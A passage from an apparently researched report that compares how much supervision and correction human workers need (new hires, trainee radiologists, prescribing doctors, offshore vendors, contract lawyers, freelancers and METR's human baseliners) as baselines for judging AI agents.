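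Employers put experienced people into more complicated jobs, so comparing hires across jobs can make beginners seem to need less help. In the SBA data, people with no relevant experience received about 164 hours of training, while those with more than a year received 178. Bishop avoided this problem by comparing two people in the same job at the same firm. Five years of relevant experience, in place of five years of other work, cut training costs by a third and raised productivity in the first two weeks by 25%.

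Larger employers also gave more help. Hires at establishments with fewer than 25 employees received about 154 hours of training, compared with more than 220 hours at those with 250 or more. The time a beginner would need to become fully trained did not differ significantly with establishment size, so harder jobs probably don't fully explain the difference. Larger employers may have had more staff free to help. These surveys measure the help employers gave, which may be more or less than the hires needed.

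### How quickly the burden falls

Employers also estimated how long someone with the right schooling but no experience would take to become fully trained in the job. The median was 6.75 weeks in the EOPP survey and 6 weeks in the SBA survey, while the means were 20.2 and 22.2 weeks. For most jobs, the three-month count of hours therefore covered the whole learning period. For a quarter of jobs, learning took at least 22 weeks, so the count covered little more than half of it at most. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting New Hires Up to Speed Quickly* gives a similar range of times to full productivity, from eight weeks in clerical jobs to 20 for professionals and more than 26 for executives.

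Managers informally trained nearly 22% of the SBA hires for at least 12 weeks. Barron and colleagues conclude that both surveys understate the training new hires receive. But measuring a longer period would add hours of work as well as hours of help, so it could still lower the ratio of help to work.

Other surveys from the same era show how much the ratio depends on the period. *Productivity Growth and Tenure* (Bishop and Stephenson, 1988) used employers' reports on 3,416 people hired for unskilled and semi-skilled jobs in 1978 and 1979. Bishop's later study included a 1987 postal survey of small businesses. In 1993, Barron and colleagues surveyed establishments with at least 100 employees.

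| Hires | Period | Hours of help from others | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small businesses, 1987 | First week | 18.4 | 46% |
| Larger establishments, 1993 | First four weeks | 53.2 | 33% |
| Unskilled and semi-skilled, 1978–79 | First month | 34.5 | 20% |
| SBA, 1992 | First three months | 92.2 | 17.7% |
| EOPP, 1982 | First three months | 75.6 | 14.5% |
| Small businesses, 1987 | Six months after the first week | 54.6 | 5% |

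The rows cover different questions and different workers, so the two from 1987 make the best comparison. Owners reported spending almost half of the new hire's first week on "training or closely supervising", and about a twentieth of the following six months. Bishop notes that his treatment of blank answers probably made these averages too low. This could have changed both averages a good deal, but it is unlikely to explain a ninefold drop between them.

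How long staff stay determines which of these two figures an agent should have to match. An employer who expects to keep staff for years should give the later figure more weight. If staff leave after a few months, the early weeks make up much more of the total.

### What employers counted

The question about "training or extra supervision" combines time spent explaining the job with time spent fixing mistakes, and the answers don't show how much went on each. A company would want to know this because the two have different implications for future supervision. If a manager spends 50 hours with a new hire and 45 of them go on explaining the job, most of that time will not be needed again, whereas 45 hours of fixing mistakes may well continue.

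At least some of the time was an investment, because the hires became more productive. The employer paid for most of it, since hires who received 10% more on-site training started on wages only about 0.5% lower in the SBA data and 0.2% lower in the EOPP data.

Employers also spent more time on recruitment when a job needed more training, and the ratios don't include that time. Careful selection may reduce later supervision, as may testing an agent before deployment. A company comparing people with agents should either count both recruitment and testing time or leave both out.

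Routine review is missing as well. Because of the word "extra", employers may leave out any checking that all staff receive, and the phrase "away from other activities" excludes help given while the supervisor carried on with something else. Checking everything, as the silent worker's supervisor did, came to 20% before any corrections. That is more than either total, 14.5% or 17.7%, yet an employer who checked all staff this way could reasonably report none of it.

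The survey ratios therefore overstate the time spent on correction and probably understate the total time spent on oversight. Comparing them with a complete log of the time someone spends on an agent would make the agent look worse than it is. For a fair comparison, the company would have to remove routine review from the agent's log or add it to the figure for new staff.

### When employers and employees describe the same weeks

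The answers also depend on employers' memory. EOPP interviewers telephoned employers in late spring 1982 about people hired before August 1981, so the three months in question had ended at least half a year earlier.

Barron and colleagues designed their 1993 survey to test such reports. They interviewed both the employer and the new hire after two weeks of work and again after four, within a couple of days of each date, so that neither had to remember far back. Any disagreement between the two accounts was therefore unlikely to be mainly due to fading memory. They completed every interview in 258 cases.

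The two reports disagreed a great deal about training. Their correlation was 0.974 for the starting wage and 0.769 for weekly hours, but 0.475 for total hours of training and 0.176 for hours of informal training by managers, which matter most here. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two reports moved exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Hours in the first four weeks | Employer's average | Employee's average | Correlation |
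|---|---|---|---|
| Informal training by managers | 26.9 | 25.6 | 0.176 |
| Informal training by co-workers | 26.3 | 19.7 | 0.379 |
| Watching others | 24.5 | 20.5 | 0.287 |
| All training | 87.5 | 71.8 | 0.475 |

Yet employers and employees reported almost the same average for managers' time. This can happen if both guess badly but are as likely to guess too high as too low, so that their errors cancel out over a couple of hundred cases. For co-workers' time, employers reported a third more than employees did. Barron and colleagues could not tell whether employers reported too much training or employees too little.

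The low correlation makes the spread of the reported hours less reliable than their average. If the two sides' errors are independent and equally large, a correlation of 0.176 means that real differences between hires account for only about 18% of the variation in the reports, and error accounts for the rest. The hire reported to have received 240 hours of a manager's time may therefore have received far less. The 18% is only a rough guide, because a few extreme answers can pull a correlation down. A company could use these surveys to estimate what new hires need on average, but should be wary of using them to estimate what the most demanding 5% need.

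The employers' and employees' averages agree, but they could both be too low. Both groups answered the same questions, so both would have left out routine review, and both might have overlooked a two-minute question at someone's desk. Surveys of workers in general suggest that such help is easy to overlook. Only 16% to 20% of workers in two national surveys reported any informal training, whereas employers in the EOPP and SBA surveys said that managers had informally trained about nine in ten new hires. Part of the gap exists because many of those workers had started their jobs years earlier. Barron and colleagues also suggest that a worker may not regard asking a colleague for advice as training, while the employer notices the interruption.

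### Apprentices

Similar, more recent surveys in Switzerland cover apprentices. The Swiss Federal University for Vocational Education and Training published the fourth in 2019, according to berufsbildung-schweiz.ch's *Cost-benefit ratios*. Swissinfo reports that more than 5,700 companies with apprentices took part and that the average gross cost per apprentice was 28,070 francs a year.

That amount can't be converted into a supervision ratio without knowing how much of it paid for trainers' time. It is also a gross cost, and *The Cost and Benefits of Work based Learning* (2016), an OECD working paper, points out that apprentices do useful work in return. The companies are unlikely to be typical either. Swissinfo cites an official estimate that only about 40% of companies that could train apprentices do so, and says that small companies have more trouble finding a suitable trainer. If companies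 that would find training expensive tend not to offer it, the average cost for those that do will be lower than it would be for employers in general.

### Getting stuck and having nothing to do

A new employee who needs help but doesn't ask for it takes up none of the supervisor's time, at least at first. In *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon (2008) watched eight recent graduates in their first six months at Microsoft for a total of 85 hours. They classified what got these developers stuck as problems of communication, collaboration, technology, cognition or orientation. *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), notes on a talk by Begel, gives the main finding as "poor communication, not technical skills".

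Suppose a developer spends three hours on a problem that a colleague could explain in ten minutes. Asking at once would take ten minutes of each person's time and save the company two hours and 40 minutes. But it would raise the supervision ratio, which counts only the colleague's ten minutes. A company that rewarded low ratios would encourage new staff to struggle alone. A later chapter in *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010) instead recommends intensive mentoring in the first month.

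Eight people at one company are too few to show how common each problem is. Microsoft also gave many new hires a mentor for their first few months, so new hires elsewhere may find it harder to get help.

In *The downside of downtime* (Brodsky and Amabile, 2018), 78.1% of employees in a nationally representative American survey said they had involuntary idle time at work, and 21.7% said they had it every day. Employees may be idle, for example, because they are waiting for customers or because their manager assigns work inefficiently (UT Austin News, *The Downside to Downtime at Work*, 2017). In the second case, the manager may have saved time on briefing but left the employee idle.

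Brodsky and Amabile estimate that employers pay about $100 billion a year in wages for idle time. 24/7 Wall St. (2018) puts this at 1.4% of American wages, or less than seven minutes of an eight-hour day. At that rate, idle time takes up about seven of 520 hours, too little to change the supervision ratios much. New hires may be idle more often than other staff, however.

The direct estimate may miss some of the loss, because people slow down to fill the time available. In one of Brodsky and Amabile's experiments, participants who expected idle time after a task took longer over it, and they slowed down more as they neared the end. They slowed down less if they expected to be free to browse the internet afterwards. A manager who timed the work might conclude that the task was hard or the employee slow, so this waste is hard to compare with an agent's unnecessary steps, which a log can record.

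## Hospital records of how often seniors correct trainee doctors

In the training surveys, employers had to estimate how much help a new hire had received months earlier. Teaching hospitals have better evidence on trainee radiologists because they keep both the trainee's report and the final one. A trainee reads each scan that comes in overnight and writes a provisional report, which the doctors treating the patient act on at once. The next morning a consultant, a senior specialist, reads the same scan and issues the final report. Researchers can compare the two reports even years later. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, points out that almost everything a radiologist decides can be reviewed this way, which is much less true of most other specialties.

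The records show how often seniors change trainees' work and how much the changes matter. They rarely include how long the checking took, which is also needed to calculate a supervision ratio.

### Three weeks of night shifts in Nottingham

*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) covers three weeks of night shifts at Nottingham University Hospitals in June and July 2022. Eleven trainees wrote provisional reports on 993 CT and MRI scans, and 48 consultants reviewed all of them the next morning. The consultants found a discrepancy, meaning any difference from their own reading, in 144 reports (14.5%).

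A trainee who had written none of the reports graded the 144 discrepancies. Of these, 88 were minor and would not have altered the patient's immediate treatment. Another 38 were significant, meaning they could have influenced treatment but were unlikely to cause lasting harm. The remaining 18 (1.8% of scans) were major, meaning they concerned critical findings that would change treatment and might affect the patient's long-term outcome. Significant and major discrepancies together came to 56, or 5.6% of scans.

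In 45 of those 56 cases the trainee had not mentioned the finding, and in the other 11 had mentioned it but misjudged it. A consultant who checked only whether the trainee's statements were true would therefore have missed four in five of the discrepancies that mattered. To find them, the consultant has to look through the whole scan again.

The rates varied a good deal with the type of scan:

| Type of scan | Scans | Any discrepancy | Potentially treatment-altering | Reviews per treatment-altering discrepancy |
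|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body (chest, abdomen, pelvis) | 278 | 21.6% | 8.3% | 12 |
| Bones, joints and spine | 116 | 17.2% | 7.8% | 13 |
| Brain and head | 506 | 11.7% | 4.5% | 22 |
| Blood vessels | 93 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 93 |
| All | 993 | 14.5% | 5.6% | 18 |

Seniority made no clear difference to how often consultants found discrepancies in trainees' reports. They found them in 12.7% of reports by trainees in their second year of specialty training, 17% to 18% of those by third- and fourth-years, and 14.4% of those by fifth-years. The extra training may still have helped, because Dean and colleagues did not measure how hard each scan was, and senior trainees may have taken the harder ones. They also left out 21 scans that senior trainees had reported without consultant review, since medical trainees are given more independence as they progress. If a hospital stops checking the work it trusts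 most, the discrepancy rate in the work it still checks will make senior trainees look worse than they are.

Two years later, Dean and colleagues checked the notes of the patients with discrepant reports and found no documented harm, even among the 18 major cases. But consultants had corrected those reports by the next morning, so the result applies to trainees whose work is fully reviewed. Nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without that review.

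### What one useful correction costs

The consultants read 993 scans and found 56 discrepancies that could have altered treatment, about one for every 18 scans. They found one major discrepancy for every 55 scans.

Dean and colleagues did not report how long the reviews took. If a review takes five minutes and a competent radiologist would need 15 minutes to report the scan from scratch, the supervision ratio is 33%, not counting time spent on the corrections. Consultants would then spend about an hour and a half on review for each correction that alters treatment. As with the silent worker, a lower correction rate would not reduce the time spent on review. If only 2.8% of reports needed such a correction, consultants would spend three hours on review for each one. The real ratio could be higher, because a consultant who is looking for things the trainee missed may need almost as long as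 the trainee did.

The reviews are still worthwhile if catching one discrepancy that changes treatment is worth more than an hour and a half of a consultant's time. Catching a missed haemorrhage is presumably worth far more.

A hospital could try to save time by reviewing only the riskier scans. If Nottingham's consultants had read only the first two types in the table, they would have done 40% of the reviews and missed 24 of the 56 treatment-altering discrepancies. Skipping only the blood-vessel scans would have saved 93 reviews and missed one significant discrepancy and no major ones. However, by the rule that divides three by the number of pieces checked, the true rate of major discrepancies in these scans could still be as high as 3.2%, which is above the hospital's average of 1.8%. To show that the rate was below 0.5%, consultants would have to review about 600 such scans without finding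 a major discrepancy, which would take more than four months at Nottingham's volume.

### Why published rates run from 2% to 15%

Dean and colleagues give rates of 2.0% to 15.1% from earlier studies of trainees' CT reports. The mix of scans could explain much of this variation, since rates within Nottingham alone ranged from 5.4% to 21.6%.

Correction rates also depend on what counts as a correction. Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, cite a study of 2,830 scans with a discrepancy rate of 2.0% overall and 1.6% for significant discrepancies. Four in five of the discrepancies were therefore significant, compared with about two in five in Nottingham, so the reviewers probably recorded few trivial changes. If we count only significant discrepancies, the gap between the two studies shrinks from sevenfold to three and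 a half times. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, where any correction counted, reviewers corrected 25.1% of daytime emergency reports and 21.9% of night-time ones. They corrected 61% of one radiologist's daytime reports and 13% of another's.

The rate also depends on who judges which misreadings matter. Friedman and colleagues asked emergency doctors in Toronto to log any misreading they considered clinically significant, for example because they had to call the patient back. In six months, the doctors logged 28 misreadings out of 18,185 images (0.15%). The rate was low partly because two thirds of the images were plain X-rays, which rarely led to an entry. But even for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, it was only 0.7%, compared with 8.3% for treatment-altering discrepancies in Nottingham's body scans. Emergency doctors may consider fewer differences important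 than radiologists do. They were also busy, and nobody checked whether they had logged everything.

Two other hospitals had rates between these extremes. Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, studied 1,250 CT scans in Pondicherry, India, and found discrepancies in 14%, close to the Nottingham rate. Unlike in Nottingham, the rate fell with experience, from 18% for first-year trainees to 7% for third-years. The exact rates are doubtful, because the counts by year add up to 152, not the 175 discrepancies reported overall. Yang, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*, studied 1,132 patients in South Korea whose doctors had consulted the trainee on call about abdominal imaging. They compared the trainee's reading with the final report and with what later treatment revealed,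 and found discrepancies in 5.6% of cases.

| Study | What counted as important | Share of cases | Reviews per important discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayakumar and colleagues | Could significantly change diagnosis or treatment | 6.0% | 17 |
| Dean and colleagues | Could have altered immediate treatment | 5.6% | 18 |
| Yang and colleagues | Bleeding, bowel obstruction, organ rupture or lost blood supply | 2.6% | 38 |
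| Friedman and colleagues | Emergency doctor thought it significant | 0.15% | 649 |

Almost any AI system that reads scans could pass or fail, depending on which figure from this table is used as the human baseline.

These studies also show that a correction can come too late to prevent every consequence of a mistake. Of the 64 South Korean patients with discrepant readings, 33 had surgery or another procedure delayed. In Toronto, the revised diagnosis came an average of 8.6 hours after the provisional one, and two thirds of the patients had already left the emergency department. A count of escaped errors should therefore include mistakes that people acted on before a reviewer found them.

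### When consultants disagree

Most of these rates rest on the assumption that the consultant's reading is correct. Brady prefers the word "discrepancy" to "error" because competent radiologists often reasonably disagree about the same scan. He describes a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without knowing what the original reports said. They found major discrepancies with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with their own earlier report in 32%. In another study he cites, specialists re-read brain scans that general radiologists had reported and found major discrepancies in 13%.

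The 26% isn't directly comparable with Nottingham's 8.3% for body scans, because Nottingham's consultants could see what the trainee had written, which probably made them more likely to agree. Some of the 56 discrepancies that altered treatment would probably have appeared even if a consultant had written the overnight reports. Friedman and colleagues cite a study in which trainees working out of hours made errors less often than certified radiologists disagreed with each other. Fully qualified radiologists also make more mistakes on body CT scans during evening and night shifts, according to AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*. Part of the difference between a trainee's report and a consultant's could therefore come from the time of day.

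A hospital would need to know how often consultants change one another's overnight reports to work out how many discrepancies are due to trainees' inexperience. If consultants made treatment-altering changes to 3% of one another's reports, inexperience would account for only 2.6 of the 5.6 percentage points, and it would take 38 reviews to find one discrepancy that a consultant on the night shift would have avoided. The actual rate can't be calculated from Nottingham's figures because Dean and colleagues excluded the 11 scans that consultants had reported overnight. An AI system needs the same control, because at the assumed rate reviewers would still change 3% of its reports even if it read scans exactly as well as a consultant.

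### Prescriptions and the pharmacists who check them

Prescribing records cover far more pieces of work. The checkers are pharmacists rather than doctors, and in British hospitals they routinely check new prescriptions for inpatients. In the EQUIP study, *An in depth investigation into causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees* (Dornan, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2009), pharmacists at 20 hospital sites in north-west England recorded every prescribing error they found on seven weekdays. Panels of doctors and pharmacists then confirmed the errors and graded how much harm each could have done.

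*Prevalence, Nature, Severity and Risk Factors for Prescribing Errors in Hospital Inpatients* (Ashcroft, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) later gave slightly revised figures from the same 124,260 medication orders. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* (Ryan, Ross and colleagues, 2014) used a similar method on 44,726 prescribed items in Scottish hospitals.

| Who wrote the order | EQUIP, 2009 report | EQUIP, 2015 analysis | Scotland |
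|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in their first year after graduating | 8.4% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| Doctors in their second year | 10.3% | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Doctors in specialty training | 8.3% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| Consultants | 5.9% | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| All prescribers | 8.9% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

Second-year doctors had a higher error rate than first-years in both countries. In England, much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of orders each group wrote. Errors were most common when a patient was admitted, often because the doctor left out a medicine the patient was already taking. In the 2009 figures, second-years wrote 41% of their orders at admission, compared with 29% for first-years. After adjusting for the stage of the hospital stay and the type of prescription, Dornan and colleagues found that first-years had about 2.1 times the consultants' odds of making an error, and second-years about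 2.2 times.

Consultants made fewer errors per order than first-year doctors overall, but they made the worst errors at the same rate. In the 2009 figures, first-year doctors made 299 serious or potentially lethal errors in 50,016 orders and consultants made 19 in 3,177, which is six per thousand for both. The consultants' rate is based on very few errors, but Ashcroft and colleagues also found no significant difference in severity between grades. A hospital that relaxed its checks on consultants because of their lower overall error rate might therefore let through as many dangerous errors per order as if it had relaxed its checks on first-years.

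Pharmacists checked about 19 orders for every error that the panels graded as at least potentially significant, which is close to the 18 scans per treatment-altering discrepancy in Nottingham. Checking one prescription is presumably much quicker than re-reading a scan, but the hospitals averaged nearly 900 orders a day. At one minute per order, the checks would take a hospital's pharmacists about 15 hours a day. A record of how long consultants spent supervising their juniors would not include this time. Dornan and colleagues found from interviews that doctors relied heavily on pharmacists and nurses to find and correct their mistakes, while first-years often lacked support when prescribing.

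### How many errors do the checks catch?

Dornan and colleagues report that pharmacists intercepted "almost all errors" before they could affect patients, but the study counted only errors that pharmacists found, so it could not measure the share they missed. A correction rate of 9% could mean that doctors make errors in 9% of orders and pharmacists find every one, or that doctors make errors in 18% and pharmacists find half. The pharmacists also rarely completed the section of the forms for actual harm.

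Ryan and colleagues also surveyed junior doctors about errors they remembered making. Of the 508 who reported an error, 328 (64.6%) said it had not reached the patient. The share for all errors is probably lower, because doctors often learn of a mistake only when someone catches it. *Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (2018) estimates that 237 million medication errors occur each year. It reports that staff are likely to catch many of them before they reach the patient, but does not give a percentage.

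To measure the share of errors that staff catch, someone else has to look for errors independently. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* by auditing 35,260 medication orders at an Australian children's hospital. When the hospital used paper charts, its records contained evidence that staff had detected 9.3% of the prescribing errors. A year after it introduced electronic prescribing, the figure was 17.3%. Staff may have noticed other errors without recording them, so the true shares could be higher. The hospital, its patients and the definition of an error also differed from those in EQUIP, so these detection rates cannot be applied to the English figures.

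Most of the errors that Westbrook and colleagues found did no visible harm. Panels assessed potentially harmful errors from the paper period and the first 70 days of electronic prescribing, and linked 40 to actual harm, about 0.9% of all prescribing errors in those periods. Checking caught so few errors that it can't be the main reason for the low figure. Many errors have little effect, or the patient recovers anyway. A low rate of harm is therefore weak evidence that supervision is working, for doctors or for AI agents.

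ISQua's *What are incident reports telling us?* summarizes an audit of two adult hospitals that also found low detection of clinically important errors. The auditors found 12,567 prescribing errors and classed 539 as clinically important. Staff had left evidence of detecting 118 of these 539 (21.9%) and had reported only seven, about one in 77, to the hospitals' incident systems.

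## Contractors: outsourced work, freelance jobs and paid benchmark participants

Contractors are probably the closest human comparison to AI agents. Both usually get a written brief, know little about the client's business and hand over finished work at the end. A trainee doctor, by contrast, works in the same hospital as the consultants who check the scans, and gradually learns how they like things done. Clients know what they pay contractors, but they don't necessarily record how much time their own staff spend helping them.

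### What the client still has to do

Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, studied six projects that a large German financial company had outsourced to Indian vendors. They define extra costs as all the time, effort and resources the client spends beyond its payments to the vendor. After signing the contract, the client had four kinds of extra costs. Specification and design (working out exactly what the vendor should build) and knowledge transfer (explaining the company's business and existing systems) both count as briefing here. The other two were coordination, which included allocating work, and control, which meant making sure the vendor delivered what the client wanted, largely through monitoring and review.

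The company had no record of these hours, so Dibbern and colleagues used 27 interviews to rate each project's extra costs from low to high. The staff numbers below are for the delivery phase and exclude a few outside consultants.

| Project | Knowledge of the client needed | Client staff | Vendor staff | Extra costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | 2 | 7 | High |
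| Billing system for corporate customers | High | 1, plus several developers at times | 6 | High |
| Maintaining a payment platform | Medium to high | 7 | 15 | Medium to high |
| Maintaining a subsidiary's payment software | Medium to high | 3 | 8 | Medium to high |
| Building a financial web portal | Low to medium | 3 | 21 | Low to medium |
| Maintaining corporate customers' payment access | Medium | 1 | 7 | Low |

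The only figures are managers' estimates for the two most expensive projects. The company had planned for the vendor to do 60% of the work on the current-account system, but a manager said it did only 30%. That raised the company's share from 40% to 70%, and the added work equaled the vendor's whole contribution. On the billing system, the project manager needed three more people to coordinate the work, which added about €600,000. If they and the vendor's six developers all worked full time, the extra coordination took half as many hours as the developers worked. That is twice the top of the 15% to 25% range for new hires.

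Extra costs were mostly higher when the vendor had to know more about the client. The last project in the table cost less than this pattern would suggest, probably because the vendor's project leader and a colleague had already worked on a related project for the same client. Dibbern and colleagues found little sign that the client spent its time guarding against cheating. The vendors' staff were motivated but often didn't understand what the client needed, so a stricter contract probably would not have reduced supervision much.

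A client can deal with such a gap by teaching the contractor about the business or by writing instructions so detailed that the contractor doesn't need to understand it. On the current-account project, neither was enough. The old system contained business rules that even the department using it no longer knew about. The client's staff ended up doing part of the software design and flying to India to help with testing. One manager said they even did a technical implementation themselves to judge whether the vendor's was right. Checking work by redoing it can bring the supervision ratio to 100%, not counting the time spent on briefing.

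The vendors' staff also rarely said when they hadn't understood. On one maintenance project, they spent a long time on a document before the client discovered that they had gone in a completely different direction. The client then asked to see partial results earlier. On the current-account project, the client had the vendor's staff explain what they had just learned. Interviewees attributed this silence to Indian working culture, but many of the vendors' staff had come straight from university, and inexperience could also explain it. Dibbern and colleagues warn that everyone who selected and analysed the data was German or educated in Germany, which could have biased their view of culture.

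Companies underestimate these costs even when they expect them. Šmite, Moe and colleagues (2019) followed an offshoring pilot at a company that knew about the usual hidden costs. Total costs still deviated from the plan by 181%, and several categories overran by more than 400%. A pilot consists largely of start-up work, so the percentage overrun should fall if the relationship lasts. *What's the True Hourly Cost of Offshoring?* (2015) describes a Dutch software company that waited three years for its Indian team's true hourly cost to become comparable with that of its own staff, and five years to get close to breaking even. The main problem was turnover, because the company had to pay for each replacement to learn the job.

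Clients may still accept this burden because contractors are cheap. Suppose a contractor works as fast as an employee at half the hourly cost, and an hour of supervision costs the same as an hour of the employee's work. The saving disappears when the supervision ratio reaches 50%. If the contractor costs a tenth as much as the employee, the break-even ratio is 90%. An AI agent that costs very little to run could likewise be worth using at a ratio that few employers would accept for their own staff.

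### Lawyers who disagree about the same documents

Software projects differ too much to compare their correction rates, but legal document review is more uniform. When American companies face a lawsuit or a merger investigation, they must hand over the relevant documents, and lawyers traditionally read each one to decide whether it qualifies. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) used the records of one such review, which the telecoms company Verizon carried out when it bought its competitor MCI. In about four months, 225 lawyers coded 1.6 million documents as relevant or not, at a cost of $13.6 million, or $8.50 per document. The lawyers were contract attorneys, according to *Computer Assisted Document Categorization in eDiscovery* (2010), a blog post by Roitblat's company, OrcaTec.

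About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each coded the same random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original decisions. Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer, then settled the 1,487 cases on which the teams disagreed. The correction rates below treat each new coding as a review of an earlier one.

| Reviewer | Whose coding | Share the reviewer would have changed |
|---|---|---|
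| Team A | Original lawyers | 24.4% |
| Team B | Original lawyers | 28.0% |
| Both teams, with the senior lawyer settling disagreements | Original lawyers | 20.2% |
| Team B | Team A | 29.7% |

The contract lawyers' correction rate was 20% to 28%, but the experienced teams would have changed each other's work slightly more often (last row). As with the radiologists, we have to subtract the rate at which competent people change one another's work before blaming the worker, and here that leaves no excess corrections. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven groups of legal reviewers and also found low agreement, with no group clearly better than the rest.

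Even the raw agreement rates overstate how consistent the reviewers were. The original lawyers marked only 9.8% of the sample as relevant, so someone who marked every document irrelevant without reading it would have agreed with them 90.2% of the time, more often than either team did. Of the 488 documents the original lawyers marked as relevant, Team A marked 238 as relevant and Team B 263. The two teams' agreement with each other scored 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

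Roitblat and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to fatigue and wandering attention, and some to differences in judgment. For example, a lawyer who fears a penalty for withholding documents will mark more of them as relevant. The two teams marked 24% and 29% of the documents as relevant. After the senior lawyer settled the disagreements, 955 documents counted as relevant, and the original lawyers had missed 739 of these. If the second reading were correct, the original lawyers would have done very badly, but Roitblat and colleagues do not assume that any of the readings is correct.

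Checking this kind of work takes about as long as doing it, because the reviewer has to read the document again. In a research exercise that Roitblat and colleagues describe, volunteer assessors, mostly law students, reviewed 21.5 documents an hour. At that speed, rereading all of Verizon's documents would take about 74,000 hours. Rereading a sample of 5,000 would cost $42,500 at the original price, or 0.3% of the total. This could show how often a second reader disagrees, but it couldn't find the relevant documents that the first reviewers missed outside the sample.

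Reviewers also made mistakes in the same exercise. Teams that had searched for relevant documents could appeal the assessors' decisions to a senior authority on the topic. They appealed 966 of 13,339 decisions, about 7%, and won around 80% of the appeals. They presumably appealed the cases they expected to win, so their success rate would have been lower had they appealed every decision. Still, a client who counts every rejection as a contractor's mistake will overstate the contractor's error rate unless the contractor can object.

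Roitblat and colleagues then applied an early version of the "no worse than a person" standard. Two commercial computer systems coded the documents and agreed with the original lawyers 83.2% and 83.6% of the time, more often than either human team did. They argue that if review by lawyers is reasonable, a system that agrees with the original lawyers as well as other lawyers do should also count as reasonable. The systems also did better on a measure that ignores documents both sides call irrelevant, so their advantage did not come only from marking more documents irrelevant. However, one of the systems had used the teams' settled decisions. Matching the lawyers is also weak evidence that a system needs no checking, because the lawyers agreed so little with each other.

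### Freelance jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 real jobs from Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. Experienced freelancers broke each job into 5 to 20 requirements that a client could check. An agent passed a job only if it met every requirement labelled critical or important. If it failed, it could receive the freelancers' written comments and try again.

| Agent's model | Passed at first attempt | Passed after one round of feedback | Reviews per job passed, first attempt | Reviews per extra job passed, second attempt |
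|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The last two columns are calculated from the pass rates. When 23.3% of second attempts succeed, as with Claude Sonnet 4, a reviewer has to comment on and recheck about 4.3 jobs for each extra one that passes. Yi and colleagues asked for requirements that each take less than one or two minutes to verify, so checking a job with 20 requirements could take up to 40 minutes. Whether a second round is worthwhile depends on the value of the job. If commenting and rechecking cost $20 per job, the client pays about $86 for each extra job that passes.

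It isn't clear how much the comments helped, because Yi and colleagues did not let agents try again without feedback. Some of the rescued jobs might have passed on a second attempt anyway. They also didn't measure how often two freelancers would give the same verdict, and the legal reviews suggest this can matter a lot. All three models date from 2025 and ran with very simple tools, so the pass rates don't show what current agents can do.

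These pass rates also have no comparable human figure. The set includes only jobs that a freelancer completed and the client paid for, so the human success rate is 100% by construction. Clients may have asked for several revisions before paying, but the evaluators did not look at past messages or deliverables. A fair baseline would mean judging freelancers' first submissions against the same requirements and counting the revisions that followed.

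The way the jobs were selected also removes much of the need for briefing. Yi and colleagues kept only fixed-price jobs that had a single deliverable and that a freelancer could complete from the posted description without substantial follow-up questions. The German company's extra costs were highest on projects that lacked such a complete description. An agent could therefore do well on the selected jobs and still need a lot of explanation on work that the client hasn't fully described.

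### Skilled people who give up

Some contractors are hired to provide human baselines for AI systems. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, paid software, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals to attempt the same tasks as the AI agents it was testing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used the results to estimate each model's time horizon. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however quickly the model works.

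Most of the longer tasks came from HCAST, a set of software problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Participants averaged about five years of relevant experience and worked in the same computer environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other participants. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, but participants could give up at any point. METR defined the length of an HCAST task as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only, so successes after one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours.

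In their main text, Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes in 558 attempts, a failure rate of 49%. The 558 attempts include some at a few machine learning tasks on which participants tried to score as high as possible in eight hours. In an appendix, they report 286 successes in about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, a failure rate of 38%. METR's own employees failed 5% of the time on a separate set of tasks that took only seconds.

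Kwa and colleagues describe why participants failed but don't count how often each reason occurred. Some participants lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early if they expected to earn more on another task.

Leaving out these attempts makes sense for measuring difficulty. If someone gets bored and quits after 20 minutes, those 20 minutes don't show how long the task takes. Kwa and colleagues also give the practical reason that they would have needed far more attempts per task to estimate how the chance of success changes with time.

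*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that using only successful attempts makes hard tasks look too short, because participants could drop tasks and most had to stop after about eight hours. The post gives the example of one task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. With an eight-hour limit, the successful attempts at each task would average 4.5 hours, but 78% of people would finish the first in time and only 7% the second. A length based only on successes hides this difference, which the failure rate would show.

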